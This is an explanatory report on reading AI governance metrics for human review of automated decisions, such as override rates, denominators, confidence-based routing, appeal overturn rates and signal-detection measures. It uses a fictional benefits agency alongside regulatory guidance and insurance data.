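# Context measures for interpreting AI governance metrics: override rates, incident counts and the figures needed to read them

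## Override rates, incident counts and who asks for them

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. A staff member often reviews the AI system's output before the decision takes effect, and the organisation reports figures on how well this arrangement works. The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers replaced or changed. The incident count is the number of harmful events linked to the system that the organisation recorded. Managers, auditors and regulators use both to judge whether an organisation has its AI under control.

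Override rates and incident counts are easy to produce but hard to interpret. A low override rate may mean that the system seldom errs or that reviewers seldom check its output. An incident count may rise even as each use of the system becomes safer, because people use it more. Readers therefore need context measures, which are other figures they must read alongside a metric to understand what it means.

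### From recommendation to outcome

This section and later ones use the example of a fictional benefits agency, with invented figures. A person applies for support and submits details of income, rent and household. An AI system processes the application and recommends that the agency approve or refuse it. A caseworker, the reviewer, opens the file, sees the recommendation and either accepts it or decides the opposite. The agency then informs the applicant and, if the application is approved, starts the payments. If the applicant appeals, a tribunal may find months later that the decision was wrong.

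An override is a human reviewer's decision that replaces or changes what the AI system recommended or decided. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI outputs that a reviewer could have overridden in the same period. The agency's system makes 10,000 recommendations each month, and staff review all of them and override 500. Its monthly override rate is therefore 500 divided by a denominator of 10,000, or 5%.

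Reviewers can also intervene without an override. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists three forms of intervention in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*: overriding an output, disregarding it and suspending the system. A suspension affects every case at once. If the agency's staff switched the system off for a week because it was refusing every self-employed applicant, the month's override rate might still look ordinary.

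The point at which a person enters the process also matters. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes two arrangements. Some algorithms supply information on one aspect of a case, and a person draws the conclusion. Others deliver a complete outcome, such as a label marking a pupil as a "slacker", and a person checks it afterwards. The authority considers this later check less meaningful, especially where nobody can see how the algorithm reached the outcome. The benefits agency's caseworkers also see a complete recommendation. Their overrides are easy to count, but they can easily agree without much thought.

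An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system harmed someone or easily could have. At the agency, this might be a wrongful refusal that caused a family to fall behind on rent, or a software fault that applied last year's income limit to a whole batch of applications. Organisations define incidents differently, so their counts may not cover the same kinds of event.

Overrides affect incident counts. When a caseworker corrects a wrongful refusal, the agency logs an override and usually no incident. When the caseworker lets the refusal stand, the agency logs no override, and it records an incident only if somebody later notices the harm and reports it. An incident's reporting propensity is the chance that it is noticed and recorded. An incident count also depends on exposure, the amount of AI use in which an incident could have happened. The natural unit of exposure is decisions for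 the agency, but it might be conversations for a chatbot and miles for a self-driving car.

### The four results of a review

To judge whether an override was right, the agency needs to compare it with a reference decision, which is the best available judgement of the right answer in a case. The reference decision can be used to score both the AI and the reviewer. The agency could get one by asking a panel of senior caseworkers to decide the case without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's answer. Suppose a panel did this for all 10,000 cases in one month and found 600 of the recommendations wrong. The cases might then divide as follows.

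| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct recommendation stands: 9,300 | Reviewer replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision: 100 | 9,400 |
| **AI wrong** | Error reaches the applicant: 200 | Reviewer corrects the error: 400 | 600 |
| **Total** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Four further rates follow from these cells, each with its own denominator.

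| Term | Meaning | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | Share of AI outputs that are wrong when judged against a reference decision | 600 of 10,000, or 6% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers override | 400 of 600, or about 67% |
| False-override rate | Share of correct AI outputs that reviewers override | 100 of 9,400, or about 1.1% |
| Override precision | Share of overrides in which the reviewer was right and the AI wrong | 400 of 500, or 80% |

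In this illustration, the review reduces the number of applicants who receive a wrong decision from 600 to 300. In 200 of the remaining cases the caseworker missed the software's error, and in the other 100 the caseworker reversed a correct recommendation. An agency that knew these numbers could decide whether to focus on improving the software or training the staff.

In practice the agency would not know them. Its case-management system records what the caseworker did, which gives only the bottom row of the first table (9,500 acceptances and 500 overrides). Telling right decisions from wrong ones requires reference decisions, which take time to produce. The agency can obtain them for a sample of cases, or it can test reviewers by adding seeded cases (cases with a known answer) to the review queue. Until it does either, the 500 overrides are consistent with very different numbers in the four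 cells.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the errors that reach applicants and lowers the override rate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, as underestimating an algorithm's performance even when people know it to be more accurate. Aversion leads reviewers to reverse correct recommendations, which raises the override rate. A team with both tendencies could therefore report a rate that looks normal.

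### What regulators ask organisations to count

European regulators have a particular reason to care about human review. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction doesn't apply when a human contributes meaningfully to the decision, so organisations have an incentive to add a person for appearance's sake. European guidelines, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, say that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

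The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. Uber's software deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and drivers lost their Uber income while the deactivation lasted. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers sufficiently, and Uber has appealed. *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to the regulators, some suspensions were permanent and no human checked them for mistakes. The case therefore concerned missing review rather than poor review. A company that does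 employ reviewers has a harder task because it must show that they do more than click "accept", and an override log is an obvious place to look for evidence.

The EDPS checklist, which builds on the supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight, is the most explicit about metrics. Under the heading of treating oversight as "a safeguard, not a formality", it includes key performance indicators for oversight, with "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as examples. It also calls for organisations to review the metrics periodically and report to management. Where operators have authority to intervene, the EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides and to audit a defined share of decision logs, for instance 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.

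The EDPS gives no formula or target for either indicator. Error detection rate appears closest to the catch rate defined above, which an organisation cannot calculate from its override log alone because the log omits errors that nobody caught. Other measures the EDPS suggests in the checklist would help provide the missing information: injecting anomalies into the work and measuring how accurately and quickly operators respond, periodically testing how operators decide without the system, and documenting how often operators agree with each other. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal compliance test, so a completed copy proves little to an outsider.

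The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens took a more cautious view of the count in its March 2025 draft. It described monitoring how often an assessor rejects the algorithm's outcome as "a simple method" and a possible "starting point for further investigation". It also listed other sources of information: feedback to assessors on their accuracy, "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading data or outputs, and the number of complaints, objections and requests for human intervention from the people affected. Complaints can reveal errors that the assessor accepted, although many people who receive a wrong decision never complain.

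The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes a preceding public consultation with companies, organisations, experts and stakeholders. The final text still calls for ongoing monitoring through metrics, including override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority's press release, stresses that human intervention should not be merely symbolic.

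In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to keep a log of when a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, "including the reasons why". The reasons make the log far more useful. If 300 of the benefits agency's 500 overrides carry the note "rent figure misread from scanned document", the agency has found a fault it can fix. It learns much less if most carry no explanation or the words "professional judgement".

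Besides override counts, the ICO wants organisations to log human review decisions in general, along with the considerations behind the final decision, and to set target accuracy rates, acceptable tolerances and a sampling method for testing the system. It warns that reviewers can introduce new errors, which means that an override is not always an improvement. It also recommends a process for re-reviewing decisions in case of "one rogue human reviewer".

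Evidence from British employers suggests that nominal oversight is a practical concern. An ICO report of March 2026, based on engagement with over 30 employers, found that employers often rely solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The quality of human involvement also matters in UK law. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What is ADM*, a decision is solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment for its updated guidance cites evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

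The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm, which is a reason for caution in counting overrides. Its example is Poland's public employment services, where staff read in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned them against correcting profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm, partly because their changes were recorded. The Dutch authority thinks careful communication can reduce this effect. The ICO's broader log may also help, because reviewers who must give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it have less reason to accept one just to avoid explaining themselves.

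### Is 5% a good override rate?

The director of the benefits agency might present the 500 monthly overrides as proof that staff challenge the system. A lawyer for the applicants might reply that staff accepted 9,500 recommendations, and ask how long they spent on each. Neither can settle the matter from the override rate. A higher rate would not necessarily be reassuring. The EDPS considers that a system which needs frequent human intervention to function correctly has design deficiencies, and that an organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. The Polish example shows that a very low rate can be just as worrying.

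To answer the question, the agency needs three kinds of context. The first is denominators: the number of recommendations staff could have overridden and, for incidents, the amount of exposure over which they were counted. The second is quality measures, above all the AI error rate, the catch rate and the false-override rate, which separate useful overrides from harmful ones. The third is a record of what else changed during the period, such as a software update, a heavier workload or a different case mix (the proportions of easy, hard and other kinds of cases). The agency can keep all of this in a metric record, a document that states a metric's definition, context measures, limits, owner and history. If the override rate then drops from 5% to 3% in the month after the agency doubles each caseworker's quota, a reader of that record will at least know to ask whether staff are still checking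 the recommendations.

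## Defining an override and choosing its denominator

A metric record should begin by stating which events the organisation counts as overrides. Researchers who studied one hospital's software twice reported an override rate of 61.9% the first time and 92.9% the second, partly because they had changed their definition of an override.

The software is used in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. It checks each prescription against fixed rules on dose, age, allergies, kidney function and drug interactions, and displays a warning when a prescription breaks one. Doctors can carry on without responding. The earlier study used the computer log and counted an override whenever a doctor left the order unchanged after a warning. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) also drew on patients' medical records. Many doctors had withdrawn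 an order after a warning and then prescribed the same thing again, so the later study also counted an override when the same patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. This brought the total to 355 of 382 alerts.

The new definition probably explains only part of the gap, because Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 warnings that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had switched to a different supplier's rules. Comparing the log with the record review for the same 382 alerts avoids both problems. The log recorded 200 overrides and the review found 355, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as not overridden were eventually overridden.

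A doctor who does nothing overrides this kind of warning system, whereas a caseworker at the benefits agency who only clicks "confirm" accepts the recommendation. The hospital's 93% override rate is therefore not comparable with the agency's 5% rate, even if both organisations use the same word. Park and colleagues judged only 28 of the 382 warnings clinically appropriate, so the hospital's high rate wasn't a sign of reckless doctors.

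The agency faces similar choices. Suppose its system starts to recommend a monthly amount as well as an approval or refusal. In a month with 10,000 recommendations, staff might respond in these ways.

| What the caseworker does | Cases | Does it count as an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Decides the opposite of the recommendation | 500 | Yes |
| Accepts an approval but changes the amount | 300 | Yes, as a partial edit |
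| Passes the case to a senior colleague | 150 | Only if the colleague departs from the recommendation, as happens in 60 cases |
| Accepts, then reopens the file within 48 hours and changes the decision | 40 | Yes |
| Ignores a warning about a possible duplicate claim | 200 | Not in this rate; warnings need a rate of their own |

If the agency counts only reversed outcomes, its override rate is 5%. If it counts everything the table allows, the total is 900 and the rate is 9%. Either figure is defensible, as long as the agency says which one it uses and doesn't switch between them.

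The agency needs a rule for which partial edits count as overrides. A caseworker who corrects a misspelled street name has changed the output but not the decision, so the agency might count an edit only when it alters the amount, the start date or the reason for the decision. The report needs to list escalations separately, because a caseworker who escalates every difficult file will have an override rate near zero without having agreed with the system.

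The time limit for reopened files should fit the work. Forty-eight hours suits an emergency department, where patients move on quickly. The agency might instead set the limit at the first payment, and treat the month's figure as provisional until then. A tribunal's decision months later belongs with the appeals, not the overrides, because the reviewer didn't make it.

### What to divide by

Suppose the agency decides it can no longer review everything. The system still makes 10,000 recommendations a month, but only 2,000 go to a caseworker, and the rest take effect automatically. Of those sent to a caseworker, 400 concern failed identity checks that only the fraud unit can change, so the caseworker can only add a note. Caseworkers open the file in 1,000 of the remaining 1,600 cases and confirm the other 600 from a list on the screen. They override 100 recommendations.

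| Denominator | Cases | Override rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI outputs | 10,000 | 1% | How much review changes the system's decisions overall |
| Outputs sent to review | 2,000 | 5% | How often sending a case to review leads to a change |
| Outputs the reviewer had power to change | 1,600 | 6.25% | How often staff use the power they have |
| Outputs the reviewer opened | 1,000 | 10% | How often reading a file leads to a change |

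The agency could accurately report a 5% override rate both before and after the new arrangement, even though overrides had fallen from 500 to 100 and 8,000 applicants a month were receiving decisions that no caseworker had seen.

The denominator of the override rate defined earlier is the number of outputs that a reviewer could have overridden, here 1,600. It excludes the 400 identity cases because the caseworker had no power over them. The UK regulator ICO applies a similar test in *Meaningful human involvement*, asking whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The denominator includes the 600 unopened files because staff could have opened them. Dividing by opened files alone would raise the rate from 6.25% to 10% and hide the neglected files. The agency should separately report the share of files that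 staff opened.

### Which errors reach a reviewer

The 2,000 cases are unlikely to be a random selection. Many organisations send a case to review when the software's confidence score for its output falls below a threshold. Reviewers can then correct only the errors that received a low score.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much this selection depends on technical settings. She used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. She ran eight slightly different versions, varying details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. The versions were about equally accurate, agreeing with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. But when Yorke flagged every output with a score below 0.99, the share flagged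 was 0.9% in one version and 41.0% in another.

The default version and the one with step-by-step reasoning make a useful comparison. The last row below follows from the published percentages.

| | Default version | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human coders, all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Agreement with human coders, unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |
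| Disagreements that no reviewer would see | About 126 of 365 | About 372 of 378 |

With the default version, reviewers would have seen roughly two-thirds of the outputs that differed from the human coding. With step-by-step reasoning, they would have seen almost none, because nearly every output scored close to one, including the ones that differed. An organisation that divided overrides by flagged outputs might report a respectable rate in both cases. A catch rate that covered only flagged outputs would have the same problem.

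Yorke took the score from a point in the text that sometimes came before the final answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer. The human labels could also be wrong, and no reviewers took part. The results still show that a technical change can empty a review queue with no change in policy and little change in accuracy, but they don't establish that reasoning makes models overconfident.

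Sending cases to review only when several versions of a system disagree has a similar weakness. All eight versions gave the same answer on 908 questions, but on 191 of these that answer differed from the human label. A reviewer who received only the disputed questions would not have seen those 191. Yorke also found that leaving out the disputed questions raised the default version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed.

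The agency should therefore record the routing rule and its threshold beside the override rate, along with the date of any change to either. It also needs to check a random sample of the 8,000 recommendations that bypass review, because it cannot otherwise estimate how many errors the rule lets through.

### One rate for unevenly reviewed cases

Even when every case goes to a person, some cases may get less attention than others. In its work on recruitment, the ICO describes an employer whose software gives each candidate a red, amber or green score. The hiring manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on green candidates, looked at some amber ones and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button to reject the candidates.

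A single override rate would not reveal this pattern. Imagine a tool that assesses 1,000 candidates, recommending 200 for interview and 800 for rejection.

| Recommendation | Candidates | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| Reject | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Managers direct nearly all their scrutiny at people the tool already favoured, so they are very unlikely to notice when it mistakenly gives a strong candidate a low score. The employer could still report that managers override the tool in 5% of cases, which sounds like moderate scrutiny.

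It is unclear how common the practice is. The ICO's March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator, and the ICO says this was not an audit or investigation. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to review low scorers, but it gives no percentage. Most of the employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, so they may not have thought to look for the problem.

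The remedy is to report a separate override rate, with its own denominator, for each type of recommendation. The benefits agency should at least separate approvals from refusals, since a wrongful refusal can leave a family unable to pay rent. If almost all of its 500 overrides turned approvals into refusals, the total would give applicants little reassurance.

### Why the total belongs beside the rate

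An override rate of 5% can mean 5 people out of 100 or 50,000 out of a million. One supervisor might be able to handle 5 cases, while 50,000 could occupy an entire appeals service.

American health insurers provide a large example of rates published without totals. Many require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they agree to pay for it. New federal rules required several types of insurer to publish their approval and denial percentages by March 2026, but made the underlying counts optional. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by a US health policy research organisation, points out that a low denial rate can still mean a great many denials. A rate of zero may also be uninformative, because an insurer reporting that 0% of appeals succeeded doesn't have to say whether it received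 any.

Older data on Medicare Advantage do include the counts. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the number of requests per enrolled person and the share that each insurer denied. The last column below is the product of the two, which is the number of denials per enrolled person.

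| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per enrollee | Share denied | Denials per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevance Health | 3.0 | 4.2% | About 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | About 13 |
| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | About 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | About 36 |

UnitedHealth denies three times the share of requests that Elevance does. The two insurers have equal denials per enrolled person, and Centene stands out on that measure instead. A patient choosing a plan may care more about denials per enrolled person, while a doctor submitting a request may care more about the share of requests denied.

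Exemptions change the denominator too. Some insurers no longer require authorisation from doctors whose requests they almost always approve. As KFF explains, this removes many easy approvals from the data, so an insurer's approval rate may fall even though it treats nobody more harshly. The same would happen at the benefits agency if it stopped sending simple applications to review. The US agency that runs Medicare said in July 2026 that it expects insurers to include numerators and denominators, and has proposed making the counts compulsory.

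### Putting an interval on a small count

When the total is small, chance alone can also move the rate a long way. If a caseworker overrides 5 of 100 recommendations, the agency knows the exact rate for those cases but much less about how often that caseworker would override in the long run. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that long-run rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100.

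The usual textbook formula works badly for small counts. For 1 override in 20 cases it gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 5 overrides in 100 cases, p is 0.05 and z² is about 3.84. The first two terms in the bracket add up to 0.0692, the part after the ± sign is 0.0468, and the divisor is 1.0384. The limits are therefore about 2.2% and 11.2%. The table applies the formula to larger and smaller totals with the same 5% rate.

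| Overrides | Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 5 | 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.96% to 5.04% |

The formula assumes that cases are independent. If one faulty scanner misreads 40 rent figures and staff correct all of them, those 40 overrides have a single cause, and the interval will be too narrow.

If no overrides occur in n independent cases, the true override rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is often called the rule of three, and it matters because people readily take a count of zero to mean that overrides never happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no overrides in n cases is (1 − p)^n, and setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 100 cases without an override, the upper limit is about 3%. The approximation is rough for very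 small totals. For 10 cases it gives 30%, whereas the exact limit is 26%.

The rule can protect staff from unfair suspicion of approving everything. A caseworker who has overridden none of 60 recommendations could still have a long-run override rate as high as 3/60, or 5%, which is the agency's average. A caseworker with that rate has almost a 5% chance of recording no overrides in 60 cases, so among 40 such caseworkers, the agency should expect about two to have none by luck. A manager who wants to know whether these caseworkers are reading the files should look at more cases before drawing conclusions.

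### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Appeals seem to offer a check on decisions that takes little extra work, since someone else has already reviewed the case. But the denominator of an overturn rate includes only the people who appealed, and they may differ greatly from those who did not.

The latest full counts for Medicare Advantage are from 2024. According to KFF, insurers made 52.8 million decisions on prior authorisation and denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials at least partly. For every 1,000 denials, that works out as follows:

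- 93 denials that the insurer reversed on appeal
- 22 denials that the insurer upheld on appeal
- 885 denials that nobody appealed

Even if every reversal corrected a real error, the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 93 per 1,000, if all 885 unappealed denials were right, to 978 per 1,000, if all of them were wrong. The data therefore don't show that insurers wrongly denied 80.7% of requests. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case unappealed denials would be correct more often than appealed ones. But illness, confusion and paperwork also deter people with strong cases. The health policy researcher Miranda Yaver says in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal.

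A decision that is later reversed may still have been right on the information available at the time. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Connole that reversals often come after a doctor's office supplies documents missing from the original request. Yaver suggested that insurers should have to explain each reversal, which would help separate these cases from errors.

Overturn rates also vary with the type of care, so an average across all services would conceal differences between them. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities, although patients and doctors had appealed only 18% of denials. The companion report, *The Three Largest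 Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives an overturn rate of 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, with individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%.

Investigators have to sample the denials that nobody appealed to learn about them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined 250 denials from one week in June 2019, drawn at random within groups from 15 large insurers. Reviewers judged that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. The two figures measure different things, since the reviewers applied Medicare's rules to the case file and an appeal may bring in new documents. Still, the sample gives a far better idea of denials as a whole. A simple random sample of 250 would put the rate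 between about 9% and 18%, though the margin for this grouped sample would be somewhat different.

The 2025 percentages do not continue the 2024 series. KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the appealed denials, compared with 7.7% and 80.7% in 2024. The 2025 analysis leaves out smaller insurers, reports urgent requests separately, and weights each insurer by enrolment instead of number of requests. This weighting gives more influence to companies such as UnitedHealth that receive few requests per person and deny a larger share. These differences in method make it hard to tell whether insurers became stricter and appeals less successful.

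Insurers use staff, fixed rules and AI to handle requests, and the published totals combine all three, so none of these figures measures the performance of AI. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, according to KFF.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows how easily a figure about appeals can be presented as an algorithm's error rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used an AI model with a "90% error rate" to deny care, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. Healthcare Dive reported that, according to the suit, patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials from the tool, nH Predict. If the alleged error rate is based on those appeals, it covers about 2 in every 1,000 denials and gives almost no information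 about the other 998. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions.

The benefits agency should publish the numbers of refusals, appeals and reversals together, and have a panel decide a random sample of refusals afresh, whether or not the applicants appealed. The panel should do the same for a sample of approvals. Applicants rarely challenge a decision in their favour, so even a perfect appeals process would miss most of the payments the agency should not have made.

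## What an override rate implies about AI errors and reviewer errors

An override rate counts both corrections of wrong outputs and reversals of right ones. Simple algebra shows how much the AI's and reviewers' error rates can vary while the override rate stays the same.

Let e be the AI error rate, h the catch rate and f the false-override rate. A share e of the system's outputs is wrong, and reviewers override a share h of those, which contributes e·h to the override rate. The other outputs, a share of 1 − e, are right, and reviewers override a share f of those, which contributes (1 − e)·f. The override rate O is the sum:

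O = e·h + (1 − e)·f

In the month when a panel decided all of the benefits agency's cases again from scratch, e was 6%, h was about 67% and f was about 1.1%. The first term is therefore 4% and the second is 1%, which add up to the 5% override rate.

The same three rates give the share of final decisions that are wrong, which adds the errors that reviewers miss to those they introduce:

final error rate = e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f

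Override precision is e·h ÷ O. With p for override precision, the final error rate can also take this form:

final error rate = e − O·(2p − 1)

Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. At the agency, 80% of overrides were right, so review lowered the error rate from 6% to 3%.

These formulas for the final error rate and override precision hold for decisions with two options, such as approve or refuse, where reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one. When the system recommends a monthly amount, a caseworker may replace a wrong figure with another wrong figure. If this happens to a share w of the errors that staff catch, the final error rate rises by e·h·w, and override precision falls to e·h·(1 − w) ÷ O.

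### Three agencies with the same override rate

The equation for O has three unknowns, so very different agencies can report the same rate. At each of the three agencies below, the AI makes 10,000 recommendations a month and staff override 500.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 500 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors that staff catch | 500 | 400 | 5 |
| False overrides | 0 | 100 | 495 |
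| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Catch rate (h) | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| False-override rate (f) | 0% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Override precision | 100% | 80% | 1% |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Wrong final decisions** | **0** | **1,700** | **590** |

Version A has perfect reviewers. Version B has poor software and reviewers who miss four errors in five. Version C has excellent software, but its reviewers make the results almost six times worse than if the agency had let every recommendation stand. Its catch rate and false-override rate are both 5%, as they would be if reviewers ignored the files and overrode one recommendation in twenty at random.

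Version B also shows the limits of checking only the overrides. Its override precision is 80%, the same as at the agency in the original example, where only 300 wrong decisions remained. An auditor who examined all 500 overrides at either agency would find 400 good ones and 100 bad ones. The agencies differ in the 9,500 recommendations that staff accepted, of which 200 were wrong at the original agency and 1,600 in version B.

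Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose the original agency's rate falls from 5% to 3%. If a software update has halved the AI error rate to 3% and staff are as careful as before, wrong final decisions fall from 300 to about 200. If the software is unchanged and staff now catch only a third of its errors, wrong final decisions rise to 500.

### What one more figure can rule out

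An agency that knows its AI error rate can calculate an upper limit on the share of errors staff catch, without examining any overrides. Each caught error requires an override, so the catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the AI error rate (O ÷ e). With a 5% override rate and a 20% AI error rate, staff caught at most a quarter of the errors, and at least 1,500 of every 10,000 applicants received a wrong decision.

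When the AI error rate is lower than the override rate, at least the difference between them must be false overrides. If the system made 100 errors and staff made 500 overrides, at least 400 of the overrides reversed a correct recommendation. The table gives the full range for a 5% override rate.

| AI error rate | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest wrong final decisions per 10,000 | Most wrong final decisions per 10,000 |
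|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 400 | 600 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 500 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,500 | 2,500 |

In the second row, the override rate equals the AI error rate. This could result from perfect review, or from staff missing every error and reversing 500 correct recommendations, so the match is less reassuring than it looks.

The AI error rate is usually estimated from a sample, so the highest possible catch rate is uncertain too. If a panel checked 200 random recommendations and found 40 wrong, the 95% interval for the AI error rate would run from about 15% to 26%. The highest possible catch rate would then be between 19% and 33%, which is still low enough to worry about.

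An agency that knows the override rate (O), the AI error rate (e) and override precision (p) can calculate the catch rate, p·O ÷ e, and the false-override rate, (1 − p)·O ÷ (1 − e). For version B, an error rate of 20% and a precision of 80% give a catch rate of 20% and a false-override rate of 1.25%, as in the table.

### Better judgement or greater readiness to object

A manager who learns that staff catch only 20% of errors may tell them to challenge the system more often. Overrides will probably increase, but staff may be no better at recognising which recommendations are wrong.

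Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, separates these two things. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before objecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for both in tests where people check AI-assisted work. With the catch rate as the hit rate and the false-override rate as the false-alarm rate, they are:

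d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, and a higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

The original agency's staff have a d′ of about 2.7, version B's have 1.4 and version C's have zero. Version A's staff have no finite d′, because Φ⁻¹ of 100% is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count of overrides and one to the corresponding number of cases. This gives version A's staff a d′ of about 7. The correction matters most in short tests, where a reviewer may see only a few errors and catch them all by luck.

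The next table varies only how readily staff object, keeping version B's sensitivity at 1.4 and its AI error rate at 20%. It assumes that the evidence for right and wrong recommendations follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true of real files.

| Readiness to object | Catch rate | False-override rate | Override rate | Wrong final decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 20% | 1.25% | 5% | 1,700 |
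| Higher | 39% | 4.5% | 11% | About 1,590 |
| Higher still | 50% | 8% | 16% | About 1,650 |
| Very high | 80% | 29% | 39% | About 2,710 |

The second row shows the best result this team can get by changing only how readily it overrides. Overrides more than double, but wrong decisions fall by only 6%. In the last row, staff catch four in five of the software's errors, but total errors still exceed the 2,000 the software makes alone, so applicants would be better off with no review. A team with the original agency's sensitivity could reduce wrong decisions to about 630.

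How ready to object should a reviewer be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard answer, a minimum strength of evidence:

β* = [(1 − e) ÷ e] × [(value of leaving a correct output alone + cost of a false override) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of missing one)]

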